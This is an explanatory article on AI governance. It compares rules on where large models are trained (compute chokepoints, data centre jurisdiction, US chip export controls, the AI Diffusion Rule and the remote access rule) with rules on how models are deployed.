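# Training location as a lever for governing AI, compared with governing deployment

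## Training, deployment and the question of where to regulate

AI governance is the laws, policies and institutions that shape how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it now concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, which a few companies build at great expense and a very large number of people use. A government can influence such a model by acting on its training, when a developer's computers produce it, or on its deployment, when it becomes available outside the developer as a service or as files to download. A location control is any rule on where, or under whose territorial authority, developers may train large models. A deployment control is any rule on releasing, hosting, selling or using a model, wherever its developer trained it.

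Opinions differ on how much controls on training location can achieve. A finished model is a file that is easy to move, but the machines that produce it are large, expensive and hard to move. Which matters more depends on when in a model's life a rule takes effect, so it helps to follow one model from the beginning.

### From chips to use

Training a model requires compute, or computing power. The term covers both the available hardware and the number of operations it performs. Most of the hardware is specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many simple calculations at once. Some developers own their chips, but most rent them from cloud companies (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Renting lets a company use chips in another country over a network without importing them.

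The training run is the computation that produces or improves the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of connected nodes, in which each weight is a number giving the strength of a connection. During training, software feeds the model examples, checks its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Most of this work happens in pre-training, which the report says takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower examples and with rewards for good answers. *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* (Lehdonvirta, 2023) gives an older example, in which ChatGPT's training run would have taken about 288 years on a single GPU. Divided perfectly among the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used, the same work would take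 ten or eleven days.

The chips used in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and developers prefer to put them together in large clusters, so a run usually takes place at a single address. A run can also be spread over many smaller sites, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines methods for doing this.

Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ of them (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This total is different from a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance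 a car has travelled; the chip's rating would then be the car's speed. US export rules use a measure based on speed called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers therefore scores 8,000.

Some rules on AI models set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. From October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A model's total depends on which compute is counted. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the EU's total also includes fine-tuning (further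 training on a narrower set of data) and the generation of artificial training data.

When training ends, the developer has the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to produce output is called inference, and a company that does this for other people on its own machines is called a host. A single request takes far less compute than training, but a popular service handles so many requests that their total compute can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A host can serve users from different machines than the ones that trained the model, including machines in another country.

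The developer decides who gets a model's weights, unless someone steals them. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and its chosen hosts, and outsiders send requests through an app or a programming interface. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a finer scale, from models that no outsider can access, through hosted access and paid fine-tuning, to full publication of weights, data and code. The biggest step for a regulator is when the weights become downloadable, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

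A developer can also make extensive use of a model it has not released. Bengio and colleagues class this internal use as a form of deployment, but it is clearer to treat the two separately, because a rule that takes effect on release does not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

A model's abilities also depend on more than its own training run. Inference scaling gets better answers from the same weights by using more compute on each task. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model acquires some of the older one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Both make a model's abilities less dependent on where its developer trained it.

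### What "controlling training location" can mean

People use the phrase "training location as a lever" for policies that have little in common. Suppose a Brazilian developer wants to train a large model on American-designed chips in a Norwegian data centre run by an American cloud company.

One policy is to use export controls to keep chips out of the place where training would happen. The US rules of October 2022, for instance, prohibited the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations. This relies on a chokepoint, a scarce input with so few suppliers that controlling it controls everyone who needs it. In the example, the US government would block chip exports to Norway. That would stop every customer of the Norwegian site, Brazilian or not, but the Brazilian developer could still rent the same chips in Canada.

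Another policy is to deny the developer access to chips anywhere. Washington could allow the shipment but order the American operator to refuse this one customer, in Norway and at every other site it runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how compute providers could verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, record each customer's compute use, and restrict access for those who break the rules. The policy concerns location only in that it leaves the developer with nowhere to train. It also covers only the providers that take part, and Heim and colleagues warn that unless many countries adopt it, the work could migrate to places with weaker oversight.

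In the example, Norway has legal authority over the site itself. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) traces this authority to the territorial principle of international law, under which a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Norway could require a licence for the run or send inspectors, and its courts could decide whether the training broke Norwegian law. The United States also has a claim under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Under the same principle, Brazil has a claim over the developer. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government with a legal claim can control the run depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

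A country also needs training sites within its borders to regulate training by location. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises research that divides the world into a "Compute North", whose data centres are sufficient for developing AI, a "Compute South", whose data centres mainly run existing models, and a "Compute Desert", which has no meaningful capacity. Governments in the South and the Desert can pass laws about training on their soil, but there would be little training for those laws to cover.

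### Controls on deployment

Governments without training sites can still set conditions for entering their markets. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. Its Recital 22, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the Act to providers in third countries if they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. The Brazilian developer would owe the same duties if it had trained its model in São Paulo. Market conditions can even cover how a developer trains, for example by requiring documentation or safety tests. They have force because a developer that doesn't comply could lose customers, wherever it trains.

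Such conditions are easier to write than to enforce. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, divides countries into a few "developer states", perhaps two to four, and a large majority of "deployer states", whose companies adapt models from elsewhere. A small deployer state may have the legal authority to regulate a foreign technology company but no way to reach its staff or assets.

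Duties on hosts avoid part of that problem when the host has machines, staff or revenue within the government's reach. A government can require a cloud company to check that a model has any licence the law requires before running it, or to shut the model down after a violation. Websites that offer weights for download are hosts in a looser sense, and a government can require them to remove files. Host duties overlap somewhat with location control, because the same cloud company may rent out chips for training and also serve finished models. Refusing a customer a training run controls training, while refusing to serve the customer's finished model controls deployment. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use technical data they can already access to distinguish training from serving.

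Rules on users apply at the end of the chain. They include limits on what an employer or a hospital may do with a model, and ordinary criminal law for people who use one to commit fraud. Hacker and colleagues see an advantage for deployer states, since a local business has an office and a bank account that a local court can reach. The AI Act calls such a business a "deployer" and the developer a "provider", which can confuse readers who think of deployment as the developer's job. A requirement to keep models on domestic servers concerns location, but it is also a deployment control because it governs where a model runs and not where its developer trained it.

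### The two positions

One argument that training location matters little is that developers can build a model in one country and easily move it to others, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes. Once copies are in wide use, knowing where the model was trained doesn't show who is using them or for what. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability also falls over time, so a control aimed at that level would have to cover more and smaller developers each year. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) write in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that it might someday have to cover individual citizens. Part of what models can do now also comes from compute that hosts and users use after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls the existing regime "a governance of training" and argues that capability increasingly comes from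 sources it doesn't cover. On this view, governments should focus on where people use the models and where the harm occurs.

Sastry and colleagues start from the same ease of copying but reach the opposite conclusion, that regulators should act during training, before there is a model to copy. A single copy runs on relatively little hardware, so regulators will never find every deployment, and a criminal group or hostile state that steals the weights will not obey deployment rules. Some harms also don't require wide deployment. One person could share a dangerous pathogen design that a model produced in a single session, and a model in internal use could do damage before any release. Training, however, depends on thousands of scarce chips in a large building with a heavy power supply. Authorities can find that building, count the chips and cut off access.

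Few people favor governing only training or only deployment. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment to be part of any regime for the most capable models, and Bernardi and colleagues present their proposals as a complement to controls on development. The remaining disagreement is about how much controls on training location add to other measures.

Each argument also has a gap. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating development, but a government can do that without controlling any physical site, as the EU does when it attaches duties to market entry. Their argument supports regulating by location only if chips and buildings give governments more control over developers than market access does. The copying argument assumes that copies spread. A closed model's weights may stay on a few known servers for its whole commercial life, and during that time the model has a known location,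 though it may not be where the model was trained.

### When a lever is meaningful

A lever is meaningful if using it changes what models can do, who has them, when they get them, or what harm follows. Most of this test comes from what Sastry and colleagues call allocation, the ability to influence which AI systems are built, when, and by whom. The harm criterion comes from Bernardi and colleagues, who describe a causal chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails and break into a company's systems. A control on training location might delay the model or prevent its development. Under a deployment control, the provider might close the criminal's account. Teaching the company's staff to recognize phishing would also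 reduce the harm, although it controls neither model training nor deployment.

The rule has to be judged against what would have happened without it. If Norway refuses a permit and the Brazilian developer trains the same model in Canada, releases it in the same month and sells it to the same customers, Norway's refusal has not changed the outcome. The move puts the training run under Canadian inspectors and courts, but that matters only if their actions change the model, its spread or its effects.

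Delay counts as a change, and its value depends on how people use the time. A rule can pass the test by keeping a model from criminals or by keeping a useful model from hospitals, so passing doesn't show that the change is good. A control can also affect one outcome and not another. For example, keeping chips out of a country may change who trains the most capable model first without changing what people in that country can download a year later.

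## Why large training runs are tied to a few places

Governments can control training by location only if few places can hold a large training run and officials can find those places. Sastry and colleagues make the standard case, known as the chokepoint argument, that both conditions hold for the most capable models. They base it on the importance of compute, the physical nature of chips, and the small number of companies that make them.

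### The chokepoint argument

Researchers have found that a model's errors fall smoothly as developers increase its training compute, data and size, a pattern known as scaling laws. Developers can therefore get a better model fairly dependably by using more compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips and building larger clusters. The pace has hardly changed since that report. Our World in Data, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth at roughly 4.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2026.

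Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable because chips are physical objects. Data and algorithms also matter, but they are information, so anyone with a copy can make another.

A large training run is detectable because the cluster it needs is hard to hide. In early 2024, an AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips, drew dozens of megawatts and filled a building the size of several football fields, for which the owner needed permits and a grid connection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025, Colossus, built by the AI company xAI, had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion worth of hardware, and a power demand of 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. An operator could still put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, at extra cost. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers,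 so a regulator looking at satellite images may not know which ones contain AI chips. The images also don't show what the chips are computing, so the regulator needs records from the operator to find out.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most simply by unplugging it. A chip running one customer's job is also unavailable to everyone else. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm this way. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

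Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed and memory. They can then work out the largest training run a cluster could complete in a given time. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC of Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Chip design is more competitive when the count includes chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Nvidia's share of all AI compute at just over 60%, with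 much of the rest from Google and Amazon. But TSMC still makes almost every leading AI chip, so competition in design has not made manufacturing less concentrated.

A buyer that these companies turn away has few alternatives. The Chinese company Huawei makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. New factories take years to build. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, chip production now limits how fast anyone can add AI compute, which gives the United States more leverage over who gets it.

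Sastry and colleagues apply this conclusion only to industrial-scale compute, and they accept that a specialised model could have dangerous abilities with far less.

### How many chips a run needs

The size of a training run, the number of chips and the time available are connected by a simple formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Chips run below peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

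A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,500 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days. The H100 is a 2023 chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Its peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming a reasonable utilisation of 40%, each chip performs about 396 trillion useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ over 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

The table uses the same assumptions for three sizes of run. The largest is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and which has the highest figure in the data Our World in Data presents. The power figures assume that each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs as much electricity as a chip in Colossus did.

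| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 5 MW |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 49 MW |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 306,000 | 460 MW |

These are not the numbers of chips that developers actually used. A developer needs fewer chips if it uses newer, faster ones or trains for longer. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would take a little under ten months on 10,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, finishing it in 90 days would take 43,300 H100s.

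Outside analysts can also use the formula to estimate a run's training compute. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, when a developer does not publish this figure, Epoch AI may estimate it from details of the hardware and how long the developer used it. This has become harder, and about half the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

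Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same total computing power). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,500 of these, or about one in 500, for three months. A country with only 1% of the world's compute could carry out five such runs at once if its chips were in suitable clusters. Even using all its chips, it could not complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 90 days. Chip scarcity therefore ties the very largest runs to a few places, but it has much less effect on runs at a fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, which more sites can reach every year.

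### Where the chips are

Most of the chips are in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, adds that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

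Epoch AI made the estimate mainly from customs records. This was possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory mounts the finished chip and connects it to its memory. A small research group could thus follow most of the world's AI compute in trade statistics, which is good evidence that chips are detectable, though smuggled chips are harder to follow.

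An older count by a different method gave a similar result. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of known GPU clusters and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese figures in this data are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

AI compute is also unevenly distributed among individual data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, but few of them matter for the largest training runs. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI list of just over 60 very large AI data centres that were operating or under construction worldwide in July 2026. Together they have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's AI compute. This implies a world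 total of 44 million, far above Stanford's figure, so the shares calculated above may be too high. Three of the sites are in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Other countries may not have anything to regulate. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, divides the world into a Compute North, a Compute South and a Compute Desert. Cloud companies divide their infrastructure into regions, each a group of linked data centres near a particular city, and customers choose which region their work runs in. In October 2023, the researchers listed every region of six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China) and recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could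 rent in each. They also interviewed ten experts from government, research and the cloud industry.

They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, with 27 in China, 22 in the United States and 52 elsewhere. The Chinese regions had older chips than the American ones. The H100, then the newest chip, was available only in eight American regions and one Dutch region.

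The three groups follow from the chips on offer:

- The Compute North has at least one region with the H100 or its 2020 predecessor, the A100, which are suitable for training. It consists of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, India, Britain and several EU members. Their governments could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before allowing training to begin.
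- The Compute South is a group of 13 countries, among them Brazil, Indonesia and Switzerland, whose regions offered only the V100 from 2017. That chip is slow for training but adequate for running finished models. These governments could decide which models may run on local machines.
- The Compute Desert is everyone else. Businesses there depend on models that other people train and run abroad. Rich countries in this group may have diplomatic influence or the money to build their own machines. Poor ones have few prospects of using compute to influence AI at all.

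The census was a rough first attempt. It counted regions, not chips, so a country belonged to the Compute North even if its only suitable region had a few A100s, far too few for 10²⁶ FLOP. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also left out Google's own AI chips, companies' private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland falls in the Desert by this method, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The world's AI compute has grown more than threefold a year since 2022, so most of today's chips arrived after the census. The census's lasting contribution is the distinction between having compute and having compute that is useful for training, and newer figures show no sign that this gap is closing.

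One explanation for this pattern comes from the interviews. The first large group of companies training AI models was in the United States, and cloud companies put their best chips near them. When demand grew elsewhere, developers could send their training work to American data centres with little loss of performance, so there was no strong reason to build the same capacity in other countries. Companies do have a reason to place weaker chips close to users around the world for running models, because a voice assistant, for example, responds more slowly if its server is far away.

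A training run doesn't have to be near anyone in particular. This has made location control easier by letting developers concentrate chips in a few places, but it also makes control harder because a developer can move its run to any other place with enough chips.

### Who has authority over a site

Countries other than the host can also have power over a data centre. In the earlier example of the Norwegian site, Norway has authority as the host, while the United States has authority over the operator and can also restrict the supply of chips.

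The host's authority is the easiest to enforce. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a state that applies its laws to infrastructure abroad may have trouble enforcing them and may meet resistance from other governments. Norway has begun to use its authority as a host by requiring data centre operators to register and provide basic details of their capacity and workloads. It could also refuse a building permit or cut off the electricity.

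The operator's home state has less direct control, but that control can extend over many countries at once. To estimate how far it extends, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries, found some in 123, and recorded who ran each one. Because chip counts are rarely public, they used investment size as a proxy for computing capacity. Investment in the projects, some of which were only planned, totalled $360 billion.

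American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value, which is probably an underestimate because information about China is scarce. Domestic companies outside the United States and China operated only 11% by value. The American share could be considerably higher than 48%, since the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. American companies account for three-quarters of the value for which an operator is known.

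The 48% is best treated as a first estimate, because the data end in the third quarter of 2024 and a dollar buys different amounts of computing power in different countries. The search also began with a question about "sovereign compute projects", so the sample may lean towards facilities presented as national projects. If so, the result is more striking, because governments wanted these facilities to reduce their dependence on foreigners.

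About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, leaving 18% for everyone else. If American companies operate about half of that 18%, the US government has a legal claim, as host or as the operator's home state, over roughly four-fifths of the world's AI compute. This estimate combines two datasets that measure different things. Ownership is even more concentrated than operation. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, so an instruction to one of these five companies can also affect the developers that use its chips.

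A legal claim over a company or site does not by itself give a government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the positions that countries hold through their companies with those they hold through their territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its soil, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. The law may also cover less than a government needs. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for example, allows American law enforcement to obtain data that American companies hold abroad, but it does not provide a power to stop a training run.

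The chip supplier's home state acts earlier than the others, through export rules that let it decide who receives new chips. Its leverage is greatest when buyers need chips urgently and have no other source. Once the chips have arrived, they keep working without the state's permission, and it may not know where they are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses proposals to address this by verifying chips' locations. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. By the formula above, that is enough for 20 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Richardson and colleagues see authority over operators as a complement to export controls because it applies to chips that are already in place.

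All of these governments can stop a run more easily than they can make one happen. Norway can cut the power, and the United States can order the operator to drop the customer, without the other's consent. But if Norway wanted a run to go ahead over American objections, it would have to find another operator or take over the site, and then manage without American support and replacement chips. A country that wants a training site for the sake of independence needs all three kinds of authority, or partners it trusts for those it lacks, while a country that only wants to prevent certain runs needs just one, provided that the developer cannot train elsewhere.

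### Training across several sites

Developers still prefer to train a model at one site, as assumed so far, but the largest runs are outgrowing single sites. The data centres on Epoch AI's list of very large sites have an average capacity of just under 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, a data centre of that size would need about four and a half months for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Electricity is also a limit, because one local grid may be unable to supply the whole load, while grids in several regions may each be able to supply part of it.

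Developers can get around both limits by spreading a run across connected data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites a 2025 feasibility study that concluded this was technically possible, using the example of 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and a total power demand of 10 gigawatts. Developers have already trained some models with distributed methods, and Google and other companies are working to improve these methods.

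Splitting a training run across large connected sites does little to hide it. The 23 data centres in the illustration would draw an average of about 435 megawatts each, more than Colossus needed in March 2025, so regulators could find each one by its buildings and power supply. Smaller sites are a more difficult problem for regulators. Research suggests that a well-funded developer could train a large model across many sites that are each too small for proposed monitoring rules to cover, though less efficiently than in one place.

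Splitting a training run across countries weakens the host governments more than the government of the operator's home country, even when the sites are large and visible. For most of the largest cloud companies, that home country is the United States. If a run is split between Texas and Tennessee, the US government has as much power over it as if it were at one site. If it is split between Norway and Canada, each government can inspect only the machines on its own territory, and may be unable to tell from them how large the whole run is. If Norway refused to host its part, the developer would lose some of the chips but could continue more slowly with the rest or add a site elsewhere. The company that operates all the sites can see the entire run, and so can a government with the power to demand its records.

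## Rules on where chips go and where data centres are built

A government can influence where training happens by controlling the supply of chips or by deciding whether anyone may build data centres to house them. The main examples of both are American. The federal government has repeatedly rewritten its chip export rules since 2022, and a growing number of towns and counties refuse new data centres.

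### Export controls that follow the shipment

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need a licence and who gets one. The present controls began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), which covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. Companies needed a licence to send these to China, and BIS would normally refuse.

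TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so a chip can go from the factory to a buyer without entering the United States. BIS still claims authority over it under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

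The first version of the controls was easy to design around. It covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and legally sold the slower versions to Chinese companies as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the limit on connections and relied mainly on TPP, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that fell below the new limits.

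The same revision, in force from 17 November 2023, also changed whose purchases needed a licence. Until then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could import chips that its parent could not. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since then, the seller has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, even when the chips are going somewhere else. D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS issued the guidance in May 2026 because companies were unsure whether the requirement still applied. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the confusion to BIS's decision a year earlier not to enforce a later, broader rule, the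 AI Diffusion Rule.

Buyers who wanted restricted chips in China turned to smugglers. The chip research company SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China (reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is about a million H100s at the power per chip of xAI's Colossus, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate, though Epoch's covers only the period to the end of 2025.

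Chinese companies could also rent computing power legally. BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's analysis. The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results of its computations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reported that cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers were reserving much of the capacity under contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state had sought restricted technology through clouds in third countries. All of this was legal in May 2026, and would have been legal even in a data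 centre in the United States.

Analysts disagree about how much the controls slowed Chinese developers, but controls on shipments could at most keep chips out of China. A developer in Shenzhen could still train on the same chips in Malaysia. The United States had a little more control over those chips than over smuggled ones, because the Malaysian operator needed American suppliers for its next order, but BIS had no rule that used this leverage.

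### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration made the most explicit attempt so far to decide where companies train the largest models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that favoured American allies. It also put an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

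*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that demand for compute was growing too fast for the United States to house all of it, but every data centre abroad gave smugglers another opportunity. The rule therefore let companies build abroad but limited how much they could build in each place.

SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes three tiers of countries. Tier 1, the United States and 18 major allies and partners, could import chips fairly freely. Tier 3, the 23 countries under an arms embargo plus Macau, could expect to be refused. Tier 2 was every other country, including both Singapore, which the United States trusts with F-35 fighter jets, and Yemen.

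Each Tier 2 country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count against it, and companies that met security standards could apply for more. The large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build in Tier 2 if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three-quarters in Tier 1 as a whole, and put no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Brazil. One of the exceptions required the buyer to give a certification that also covered rented access to the chips. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, BIS had to receive it before the first shipment if the order exceeded 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

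These allocations limited the size of training runs a Tier 2 country could host, but did not prohibit training there. If a country put its whole default allocation in one cluster, the cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for one of the larger models of early 2025. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take it about a year and a half. The largest runs would have stayed in Tier 1 mainly because they grew too large for a Tier 2 country's allocation.

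The control on weights required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Without it, a developer could have trained a model in Texas and copied it to a country that could not import enough chips to train such a model. The control did not apply to open-weight models, because US export rules do not cover published information. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights.

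The rule never had a chance to work. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also removed the export category for model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. American export rules now restrict the chips that train a model much more tightly than they restrict the model. Companies and allies disliked the allocations enough to fight them, but there is no evidence on whether the allocations would have moved any training.

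### Sales of the H200 to China

A year later, in January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy by replacing the near-automatic refusal of licences for some chips going to China with case-by-case review. The most important of these chips is Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as well suited to large-scale training as well as inference. The H20, the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy before, is an estimated one-sixth as powerful.

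The text in the Federal Register attaches conditions to each licence. The seller may ship to China no more than 50% of the volume of the same product that it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country. The buyer must screen its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must list any remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent company is headquartered there.

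The volume condition still allows large exports. If American customers had taken 200,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive 100,000. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, twice what the Diffusion Rule's default allocation would have allowed a friendly Tier 2 country such as Singapore. The screening condition relies on the buyer to carry it out. Once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, American inspectors cannot visit without China's consent, and BIS can punish a buyer that gives access to people it should have screened out mainly by refusing its next licence.

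### The remote access rule

Renting was the largest remaining gap. The US government reviewed remote access in August 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K3. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and added 15 C.F.R. § 744.24 to the export regulations. A chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from Macau or a D:5 country.

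Under the headquarters test, which has applied to purchases since 2023, a customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that rents chips in Norway is therefore covered, but an independent Singaporean company is not, and nor is the Brazilian developer in the earlier example. Indirect access counts too, so a licence is still needed when a Chinese customer rents through a reseller. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which is why BIS also expects suppliers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A company that really moves its headquarters out of China is harder to deal with, because the licence requirement depends on the location of the headquarters rather than on Chinese ownership.

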